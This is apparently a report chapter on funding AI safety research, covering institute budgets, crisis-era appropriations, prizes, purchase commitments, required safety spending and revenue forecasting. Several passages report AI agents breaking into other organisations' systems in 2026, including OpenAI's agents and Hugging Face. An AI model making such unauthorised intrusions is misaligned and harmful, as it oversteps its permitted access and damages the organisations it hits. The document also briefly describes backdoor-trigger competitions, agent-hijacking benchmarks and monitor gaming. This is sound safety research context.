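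After the president signs a spending bill, NIST drafts a spending plan. The Commerce Department and the White House budget office review the plan, and Congress approves it before NIST gets the money (Szakal, 2025, *NIST Budget Update*). An agency can spend its money on its own staff or on outside researchers. For outside research, it publishes a call for proposals, chooses the winners, and later decides whether to renew their grants.

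A programme can lose money at any of these steps. Congress can approve less than the president requested. It can also miss its deadline and pass a stopgap, which usually keeps spending at the previous year's level and so delays any increase.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which can cut the institute's funding without any vote on the institute itself. DSIT (2025) reserved the right to move money away from programmes that underspend or perform poorly. For 2026–27, DSIT asked Parliament for £15.2 billion of capital spending, the category that includes research. The institute's planned £60 million is about 0.4% of that.

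A programme can also change purpose without losing funding. A new minister can rename an institute and rewrite its mission, or officials can write a call for proposals that favours cybersecurity over interpretability.

Short grants add the risk that funding won't be renewed. In February 2026, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed C$1 million to four AI safety projects. Each gets C$165,000 for one year and might get a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs C$660,000, so CIFAR would need more money to renew all four in full. A professor could hardly promise a doctoral student four years of work on such a grant.

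### Institute budgets and research grants

An institute's operating budget pays mainly for its own staff and tests, while research grants pay people elsewhere. An institute may fund grants from its operating budget, so the two can overlap.

| Programme | What it mainly pays for | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own staff and testing | £60 million a year | April 2026 to March 2030 |
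| Alignment Project, led by the UK | Outside research | About £27 million | Total by February 2026 |
| US AI testing centre | Its own staff and testing | $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Its own work and outside research | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 |
| CIFAR's Alignment Project awards | Outside research | C$1 million | Announced February 2026 |
| EU AI Office safety tender | Contractors | Up to €9.08 million | Tender in 2025 |

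The £240 million that the press reported for the UK institute is a four-year settlement. That is £60 million a year, 9% less than the £66 million budget for 2025–26, even before inflation. DSIT intended the settlement to maintain current operations.

The government has also announced this money more than once. It was part of the £2 billion for AI in the June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and DSIT published the yearly figures that October. Adding up the announcements would overstate the total as £480 million.

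The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems follow people's intentions. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from several funders and later received £5.6 million from OpenAI. About a fifth of this government-led fund comes from a company whose models the institute tests. CIFAR's four awards are also part of the project, so adding national totals could count them twice. The institute also has a smaller grant scheme, a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

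The US Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI work in fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for the testing centre, according to a letter to House leaders published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. Gates and Szakal put the centre's budget at $11 million.

The EU's tender is different because the AI Office wants help enforcing the EU's AI law. It invited companies and research groups to bid for work on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The work could produce useful tests, but contractors have less freedom than grant recipients to choose what they study. The €9.08 million is a maximum, so the AI Office may spend less.

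### Capability funding in the same budgets

The UK publishes enough figures to roughly compare capability and safety funding. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years from 2026, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is almost seven times the AI Security Institute's £240 million for the same period.

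The government has also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to Out-Law News, and up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. These programmes bring capability funding to about £2.85 billion, or 12 times the institute's budget.

This ratio is very approximate. Some of the £1.6 billion probably pays for safety research, some may overlap with the other programmes, and scientists will use the supercomputer for much more than AI. The total also leaves out defence, for which there is no comparable AI figure.

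American defence requests show how large that omission could be. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Trump administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure for fiscal year 2027. That is about 1,600 times the $28 million it requested for the testing centre for the same year. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the administration has also pledged $5 billion for AI in science, even though overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027.

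Congress may never approve the $46 billion. The administration wanted it passed through reconciliation, a process that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel has said that Congress is out of time for that, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

### Whether crises produce lasting budgets

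New appropriations can fall quickly after a crisis, as they did for the US Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. Congress gave the fund an extra $1 billion in 2021, during the pandemic and a few months after the discovery of a major Russian hacking campaign against federal agencies. By 2026, Senate appropriators were backing $5 million, matching the House proposal. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports both figures.

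| Fiscal year | What Congress provided |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $100 million |
| 2019 to 2021 | $25 million a year |
| 2021, pandemic relief law | $1 billion extra |
| 2023 | $50 million |
| 2024 | Nothing new listed, and Congress took back $100 million |
| 2026 | $5 million |

Five years after the extra $1 billion, the annual appropriation was a fifth of what it had been before. House and Senate committees have proposed another $5 million for 2027, while the White House requested no new appropriation.

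Work continued after the appropriations ended. The fund has invested more than $1.1 billion in 74 projects, presumably mostly from the 2021 money. A large one-off payment can support several years of research, but researchers still need a new funder when it runs out.

Funding for public-health preparedness held up better. After someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress raised its main preparedness grants to states and cities from tens of millions of dollars to about $940 million in 2002. By 2020, the grants had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half the 2002 level after inflation but still far more than before the attacks.

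One likely reason for the difference is that the health grants paid for permanent staff in every state, so a deep cut would have eliminated jobs in every senator's constituency. The technology fund paid for projects that ended. If the same holds for AI safety, a crisis will probably affect funding for longer if governments spend the money on permanent staff rather than on a single round of grants.

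### Funding since the 2026 incidents

Since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, the UK has announced more new money than any other government. In October, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

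The British government announced the package two days after newly discovered flaws in the programming language PHP led organisations around the world to shut down websites, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The incidents may not be the only cause, because the government had probably been planning much of the package before then, and the trade association techUK had already asked for more money for the institute.

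techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for AI security, but much of that is for using AI against other threats. It includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI cyber defences and £70 million for finding weaknesses in national infrastructure. The £120 million for the institute is the clearest case of new safety research funding. The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

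The Treasury did not say when the institute will get the £120 million. If it arrives evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, the institute's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it arrives all at once, the budget will triple for a year and then fall back. Parliament normally approves changes to departments' budgets early in the calendar year, so it has probably not voted on this money yet. A government with a majority rarely loses such votes, so the timing is more uncertain than the total.

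The United States has apparently appropriated no extra money for its testing centre since the incidents. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press article in La Nación, still gave the centre's budget as $10 million a year. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills for fiscal year 2027 when it began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that a stopgap lasting until 11 December keeps military construction largely at 2026 levels, and stopgaps usually treat other programmes similarly.

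NIST presented the $28 million request in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it was not a response to the incidents. The request would also cut NIST's total laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million. If Congress agreed to both, the centre would gain $17 million and NIST's other laboratory work would lose about $132 million, which might include funding for some of its other AI research.

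In November, the Senate's version was still a committee draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, proposes $1.1 billion for NIST but lists no amount for the centre.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has tried to establish the centre in law, has proposed a larger figure. A House committee advanced his bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November, House Republicans hoped to pass AI legislation that included $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Even if the legislation passes, Congress will probably have to appropriate the money separately.

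### How steady public money is

The UK institute is good evidence that public funding can last. A Conservative government created it in 2023, and the Labour government elected the next year kept it, gave it a four-year budget and then increased that budget. The FTX Future Fund, by comparison, lasted about nine months. An AI crash would reduce tax revenue, but a government could still easily afford £60 million a year.

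American budgets can also be hard to cut because the president needs Congress to agree. For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, and Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The testing centre also stayed open after a change of president.

Its purpose has been much less stable. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration announced its replacement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls "pro-innovation". It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The 2027 request would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also for work to speed up worldwide adoption of American AI.

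The centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article, and has no permanent director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please AI companies. Unpublished research is of little use to outside researchers, even if the centre's budget stays the same.

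Elections could change these priorities again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January, so unless the current one leaves the 2027 budget unfinished, the first full budget the new majority can shape will start in October 2027, about 15 months after the Hugging Face break-in.

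Governments are probably the steadiest funders of safety institutes, but not necessarily of any particular line of safety research. A forecaster could be fairly confident that the British and American institutes will both have budgets in 2029, but much less confident that the American one will be publishing research on how AI systems fail.

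## Prizes, purchase commitments and required spending

A donor or government can fund research that nobody can sell by promising money for a stated result, whoever delivers it. This is called *pull funding*, and it means the funder doesn't have to choose the researchers in advance. A grant is *push funding*, because the money arrives before the work. Governments can also subsidise companies' research, tax companies to pay for research elsewhere, or require them to spend part of their budgets on research.

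The hypothetical medical study checker described earlier illustrates how prizes, purchase commitments and required spending change a developer's expected earnings. The checker would cost $200 million to research, have a 60% chance of success, and lose the developer $56 million on average.

| Device | Smallest payment that lets the developer break even | What the funder loses if the research fails |
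|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | $56 million, or 28% of the research cost | $56 million |
| Matching funds | $28 million, if other donors give as much | $28 million |
| Prize | $93 million, if no rival can win it | Nothing |
| Advance market commitment | $9,333 on top of the price of each of 10,000 sales | Nothing |
| Payment after results | $93 million in total, paid as journals correct errors | Nothing |

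Each project needs an average of $56 million in outside money. If a project fails, the funder loses that money under a subsidy, while the developer bears the loss under a prize. A safety nonprofit with six months of cash usually can't afford to wait for a prize unless someone lends it the money, though a large AI company can. Under a purchase commitment, the funder pays only when someone buys the product, so it also avoids paying for a product that works but that nobody wants.

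Matching funds make it cheaper for other donors to give, but a bigger match doesn't necessarily attract more donations. Dean Karlan and John List sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American nonprofit. Letters offering a match raised 19% more on average than letters without one, but three-to-one matches did no better than one-to-one. Anthropic's three-to-one match for employee donations could work differently because the sums are much larger.

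A levy makes every developer help pay for research, so none can leave the expense to its rivals. Since 2005, Italy has charged drug companies 5% of what they spend on promoting medicines to doctors and has used part of the money to fund independent research. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue would have raised about $332 million in the first nine months of 2026. Subsidies require public money instead, and Tsoy's model suggests giving them to developers that would otherwise stop safety training early.

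### When a team enters a prize contest

A team that cares only about the purse will enter if its chance of winning ($p$) times the purse ($W$) is more than its cost ($K$):

$$p \times W > K$$

Suppose a prize pays $10 million, each team would spend $2 million, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem. If several succeed, they are equally likely to be first.

| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected winnings per team |
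|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5.0 million |
| 2 | 75% | $3.8 million |
| 3 | 88% | $2.9 million |
| 4 | 94% | $2.3 million |
| 5 | 97% | $1.9 million |

Four teams enter, because a fifth would expect to lose money. The fourth team raises the chance of success by only about six percentage points, so its $2 million is well spent only if the solution is worth more than $32 million to society. Below that value, the contest wastes money on duplicated effort. If the solution is worth $100 million, a fifth team would also be worthwhile, but the prize is too small to attract one.

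All of this assumes that the teams try different approaches. If they all had the same idea and would succeed or fail together, two would enter, and the second would not make success any more likely.

Grant competitions duplicate effort too, since many scientists write proposals and few win. Myers (2022) argues in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* that some of this effort is useful because planning a project is part of doing science. In his survey, scientists who spent more time raising money did not spend significantly less time on research. A losing prize entry can also be useful, but only if its makers publish it.

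### A prize that paid out and one that expired

The Ansari XPRIZE, announced in 1996, offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to space twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne won it in 2004. Supporters of prizes often point out that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million, ten times the prize money.

That ratio is a poor measure of success because it counts the teams' costs as a benefit. If another ten teams had spent a total of $50 million on copies of a design that didn't work, the ratio would have risen to 15. It also includes money that teams might have spent on spaceflight without a prize. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen put roughly $25 million into SpaceShipOne, so the $10 million prize can't have been his only motive. He presumably also valued the publicity, later business and the pleasure of going to space.

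The Google Lunar XPRIZE offered $30 million in total from 2007, mostly for landing a privately funded rover on the moon. The organisers extended the deadline several times, but it passed in March 2018 without a winner. They had paid out a little over $5 million for intermediate milestones. One finalist, the Israeli group SpaceIL, crashed its spacecraft on the moon a year later.

Supporters claim high leverage for this prize too, since the teams raised hundreds of millions of dollars. But some of that was ordinary investment in companies that also hoped to sell lunar transport to governments. A forecaster who counted the announced $30 million as research funding would have overestimated what the sponsor paid by a factor of about six and missed most of what the teams spent.

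### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An *advance market commitment* is a binding promise to buy a product that meets a set specification, or to subsidise its purchase. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to such a commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder describe the *hold-up problem* that purchase commitments address in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). A company has to pay for research and factories before it can sell a dose. Buyers can then push the price down towards the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none.

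The commitment tied the subsidy to factory capacity. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the projected need, so each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose on top of a price of at most $3.50. The $225 million covered about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of what each company would supply over ten years. If the fund had paid a bonus on every dose regardless of capacity, a sole supplier could have kept its small factory and slowly collected all the money.

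By 2020, more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. There is dispute over how much the purchase commitment added to the vaccine's effect.

The purchase commitment for pneumococcal vaccines probably did little for research. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already in advanced development when donors chose the disease, and Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) found very little effect on development times. According to a summary by Gavi, the alliance that ran the programme, the final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up products already in the pipeline.

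The evidence that the commitment increased supply is stronger. Boston Consulting Group concluded that both companies built more capacity for poor countries because of the commitment. The vaccines reached those countries a year after they reached rich countries, compared with nine years for an earlier pneumococcal vaccine. But by March 2015 Gavi had spent $1.18 billion of its other money on the vaccines, more than the $851 million from the commitment's fund, and campaigns had already persuaded many governments that they needed the vaccines.

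Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a purchase commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have been immunised. The Unjournal, which arranges outside reviews of research, notes that these figures come from rough spreadsheet comparisons. Coverage of the two vaccines could easily have risen at different speeds for reasons unrelated to how donors paid.

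Kremer and colleagues accept that they have no valid counterfactual. They argue instead that the vaccine was so cost-effective, at $83 per year of healthy life, that even a small chance of speeding it up justified the commitment. That is a good argument for taking the risk, but it would support almost any scheme with a small chance of speeding up the vaccine, including an ordinary purchase fund. All three economists also helped design the commitment.

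The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that 82% of the $1.5 billion went to GSK and Pfizer. It also blames shortages between 2012 and 2014 for delays in 23 countries, which left an estimated 26 million children without access to the vaccine. In MSF's view, donors set the price too high because they knew too little about the companies' costs.

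Donors probably paid more than they needed to, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would likely have accepted less. But donors couldn't see the companies' accounts, so they had reason to overpay rather than risk a refusal. Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 a dose was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of the companies refusing, because a refusal would have led to so many deaths.

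The shortages arose partly because donors held back some of the money to attract a third manufacturer. Boston Consulting Group found that GSK and Pfizer expanded less as a result. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only in 2019, and grants also helped it do so.

For AI safety, this is decent evidence that a purchase commitment can help spread a nearly finished product, but almost no evidence that it can produce an invention. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. A commitment would suit hardware that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them, if engineers had a working prototype and needed confidence that someone would buy thousands. Start-ups that build safety tools for a handful of AI companies also face a hold-up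 problem, because such a small group of buyers can easily push the price down.

Requiring AI companies to pay part of the price would help too. The vaccine programme asked countries to contribute, and Kremer and colleagues argue that such payments stop donors from wasting money on products that meet the specification but that users don't want.

### Which safety problems suit a prize

A prize needs a target that entrants can't meet without solving the real problem, and judges must be able to check whether they have met it. Few safety problems have such a target.

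In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked for ways to make an AI system report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. It offered up to $50,000 per proposal. Nobody had a test for a correct solution, so the center's researchers read each proposal and looked for a situation in which it would fail. They received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus smaller awards, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. The contest turned up new ideas and people, but it used a lot of expert time, so prizes like this one would do little to ease the shortage of grantmakers.

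The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, had a much clearer target. Entrants had to submit tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger, and the organisers could check an entry by running models of different sizes. They offered $250,000 but awarded only 11 of the smallest prizes, worth $55,000 in total. The winners had met the target honestly, but when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried larger models, only four of the 11 tasks still showed the pattern.

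Organisers can easily check entries against an answer that only they know. For a 2024 competition, Javier Rando and colleagues planted a different secret trigger in each of five language models and asked entrants to find them. Some of the best entries compared the models with one another, because the representations of a trigger's words had changed most in the model that contained it. However, someone checking a single suspicious model wouldn't have four related models to compare it with.

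The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, divided $250,000 in prize money among eight new safety benchmarks in 2025. One winner, AgentDojo, tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, and government testers have used it. This looks like the most useful outcome of the four, but it is hard to credit to the prize because academics build benchmarks anyway and might have published these without it.

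| Safety problem | Can judges check a solution? | How an entrant could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a model from theft | Mostly, by paying attackers to try | Protect a system too restricted to use |
| Hardware that prevents training | Mostly, by testing it against a specification | Block only the listed methods |
| Finding a planted trigger | Yes, because the organisers know it | Exploit how they planted it |
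| Catching sabotage by an AI agent | Partly, with agents built to misbehave | Tune the monitor to those agents |
| Showing that a model has no hidden goals | No | Train the model to pass the test |
| Designing good AI policy | No | Impress the judges |

Prizes would probably steer money toward security and hardware, and away from the problems with the weakest commercial case. A very large prize for "solving alignment" wouldn't change this, because the sponsor would have to trust a panel to recognise a solution, and entrants would have to trust it to pay.

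Entrants also have to trust that the money will still be there when prizes are due. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. FTX collapsed before the deadline, and the fund never paid. A sponsor can avoid this risk by putting the prize money in a separate account at the start, but then it can't invest that money elsewhere in the meantime.

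### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Most researchers who could win a safety prize already work on something else. The best evidence on what it takes to persuade them to switch topics comes from American health research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied funding calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that set aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. A typical call offered $2 million to $3 million.

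He used an algorithm to compare the text of each call with scientists' earlier papers, giving more weight to rare subjects that appeared in both. He then looked at who applied, accounting for the money on offer and the likely number of competitors. If scientists passed over well-funded calls slightly outside their field for smaller ones inside it, switching topics must be hard for them.

Redirecting scientists turned out to be very costly. Moving a scientist one standard deviation further from their earlier work took about a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), quoting an earlier draft, puts the increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small step. In Myers's example, for a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next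 testing a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV.

Similarity to a call also affected the decision to apply much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The calls temporarily changed what winners studied. Myers (2019) compared scientists with equally good applications whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder that wants a lasting field would therefore have to keep funding it or support something that researchers are less likely to abandon than a project.

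Targeted calls may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers found that they seemed to attract more productive scientists.

AI researchers can probably switch topics more easily than medical researchers. A biomedical laboratory may own machines that cost more than $100,000 each and are useless for another topic, while an AI researcher can often reuse the same code and chips. Myers's estimate may be high even for medicine, because NIH staff use these calls partly to fill gaps that scientists have avoided. But AI companies pay their researchers so much that a fourfold increase in a grant might not tempt them. Prizes of a few thousand dollars will mostly attract people who already work on similar topics.

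### A required share for safety

A spending requirement can fund research without relying on incentives. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that companies profit from AI while society bears much of the harm, and that making models more capable won't by itself solve the safety problems. Metaverse Post's *AI Companies Should Spend 30% of Their Funding on R&D in Safety* reports that a 2023 draft made the same request. For comparison, Metaverse Post describes a shared fund for safety research that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors had just set up with a little over $10 million.

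A rule requiring AI developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety would make every dollar of other research cost $1.50, because the company would also have to spend 50 cents on safety. If the rule covered all developers, none would fall behind a rival by complying. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training, research and internal compute in the first half of 2026, including roughly $360 million on safety. Under the rule, it would have spent nearly $2 billion on safety. The difference is almost as much as donors are expected to give to AI safety that year.

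The easiest way to comply would be to reclassify existing work as safety research. Anthropic's 6% figure excludes work that helps safety and capabilities equally. If such work used another 28% of its research compute, Anthropic could pass the one-third mark by counting it as safety.

Companies relabel spending when a threshold gives them a reason to. China lowers taxes for firms that spend more than a set share of their revenue on research. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending these firms reported. Relabelling would be even harder for an auditor to detect in AI safety, where researchers disagree about what counts as safety work. A company could also meet a spending target by charging its safety team a high internal price for chips, or by running expensive experiments that produced no new knowledge.

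A spending minimum can also become a maximum. A 2013 Indian law directed large companies to spend at least 2% of their profits on social causes. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found that companies spending less than 2% increased their spending, while large companies that had been spending more cut back.

No major developer or law appears to have adopted a one-third share. OpenAI's 20% pledge to its short-lived Superalignment team came closest. OpenAI's safety standards still included a 20% allocation of compute in May 2026, with no explanation of how the company measures or reports it, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026).

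California may be the first to try requiring safety research by law. State senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would make major developers devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish the amounts and accept independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). KALW doesn't give the percentage, which could be high enough to move a lot of money into safety research or low enough that developers already meet it.

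Anthropic's draft federal law would require testing, safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists no requirement to spend a set percentage on safety. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation. If Congress passed it in that form, California might keep the power to set a percentage but have trouble checking whether companies complied.

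## Forecasting funding from trends, comparable cases and economic models

Extending past spending trends mostly predicts how much funding there will be. Counting how similar cases turned out is best suited to predicting how long funding will last. Estimating what research is worth to its funders can explain why one topic gets more than another. Publication records are a fourth source of evidence, but only about topics.

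### Fitting a line to past spending

Trend extrapolation needs several years of spending or revenue, measured the same way each year. The forecaster takes logarithms, because steady percentage growth then looks like a straight line, and finds the line that fits best:

$$\ln S_t = \alpha + \beta t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $S_t$ is spending in year $t$, $\beta$ sets the growth rate, and $\varepsilon_t$ is how far each year falls from the line. The forecast for a later year $T$ is $e^{\alpha + \beta T}$.

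Anthropic's revenue for 2023 to 2025 ($41 million, $386 million and $4,585 million) makes a simple example. The best line through these three points has a $\beta$ of 2.36, so revenue multiplies by about 10.6 each year. Extending it gives $46.6 billion for 2026. The interval around that forecast, in logarithms, is

$$\pm\, c \times s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(T - \bar{t})^2}{\sum (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

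where $s$ is the typical distance of the points from the line, $n$ is the number of points and $\bar{t}$ is their average year. The multiplier $c$ is larger when there are fewer points. The three points lie close to the line ($s$ is 0.095, or about 10%), but with so few of them $c$ is 6.3 for a 90% interval, which runs from $16 billion to $139 billion.

The central forecast looks very good. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. But nobody outside the company could have made this forecast in January, because Anthropic didn't publish the figures until October.

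The same line gives $493 billion for 2027, which is much less believable. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. If that pace lasted a year, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold, less than half the growth the line implies. The interval doesn't account for slowing growth, because it measures scatter around the line and assumes that the line stays straight.

### The record on capital spending

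Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Because the companies define capital spending differently, Epoch AI used their regulatory filings to calculate it as cash spent on property and equipment plus new finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Over the 11 quarters from spring 2023 to the end of 2025, spending grew by 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%.

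According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, extending the trend in five hyperscalers' capital spending gave $770 billion for 2026, but companies and analysts expected slower growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that first-quarter spending was on trend. The five companies spent $330 billion in the first half, and analysts expect another $469 billion in the second, according to Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*. If the total reaches $799 billion, the trend forecast would be about 4% too low.

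Wall Street analysts did much worse. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their average forecast implied growth of roughly 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Goldman Sachs' own estimate for 2025 was $253 billion in September 2024, according to the investment newsletter I/O Fund. The consensus forecast for 2026 rose by 65% during 2025 to about $518 billion, according to Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, which implies a starting figure of about $314 billion.

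| Forecast | Made | Amount | Outcome or latest estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, for 2025 | September 2024 | $253 billion | $410 billion | 38% too low |
| Analysts' consensus, for 2026 | Start of 2025 | About $314 billion | $799 billion | 61% too low |
| Analysts' consensus, for 2026 | December 2025 | $527 billion | $799 billion | 34% too low |
| Epoch AI's trend, for 2026 | Early 2026 | $770 billion | $799 billion | 4% too low |

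The errors are approximate because the forecasts may not all cover the same companies. Epoch AI also had an advantage because it forecast last and knew how 2025 had ended. But the analysts' errors are too large and consistent for either problem to explain. One likely cause is that analysts rely on what companies tell them. Even the companies' own guidance in January 2026, about $640 billion for the four largest, was about 12% below what they had come to expect by October.

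Correcting early forecasts for analysts' usual caution would still have left them well below current estimates. Tiger Brokers reports that forecasts for fiscal year 2027 have risen by an average of 183%, compared with 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet started at $82 billion and is now $301 billion, whereas adding the usual 33% would have given $109 billion.

Growth was steady and fast from 2024 to 2026, so those years don't show that extrapolation beats analysts in general. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has figures going back to 2020, which allow a longer test. The table shows how accurate a forecast would have been if it had assumed each year that the previous year's growth rate would repeat.

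| Year | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $177 billion | $159 billion | 11% too high |
| 2023 | $193 billion | $154 billion | 25% too high |
| 2024 | $149 billion | $241 billion | 38% too low |
| 2025 | $377 billion | $416 billion | 9% too low |
| 2026 | $718 billion | $777 billion (estimate) | 8% too low |

The rule failed in 2023, when spending fell slightly, and again in 2024, when it rose sharply. The analysts' 20% would have given $185 billion for 2024, which was also too low but closer. The last row is less certain than the others. Vanguard labels the 2026 figure "actual" although the year isn't over. Its 2025 total matches the four-company count in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, but its 2026 total is higher than those four companies' guidance, so Vanguard may have added a company.

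This trend has worked for three years, but it can't continue for long at this speed. Growth of 72% a year would take the five companies from $770 billion in 2026 to $6.7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of today's American GDP. Vanguard shows a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion for each year from 2027 to 2030, so the two forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of more than five. Analysts' forecasts have been far too low so far, but I expect the trend to be the one that is wrong this time.

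### The record on AI developers' revenue

Reuters, The New York Times and The Information have reported several revenue forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic gave investors. Most of these forecasts were far too low, even though a company raising money has a reason to be optimistic.

| Forecast | Reported | Amount | Outcome | Outcome as a multiple of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 revenue | December 2022 | $1 billion | About $3.7 billion | 3.7 |
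| OpenAI's 2025 revenue | September 2024 | $11.6 billion | About $13 billion | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's 2025 revenue, base case | February 2025 | $2.2 billion | $4.6 billion | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2026 | October 2025 | $20 billion to $26 billion | About $80 billion by the end of October | 3.1 to 4 |

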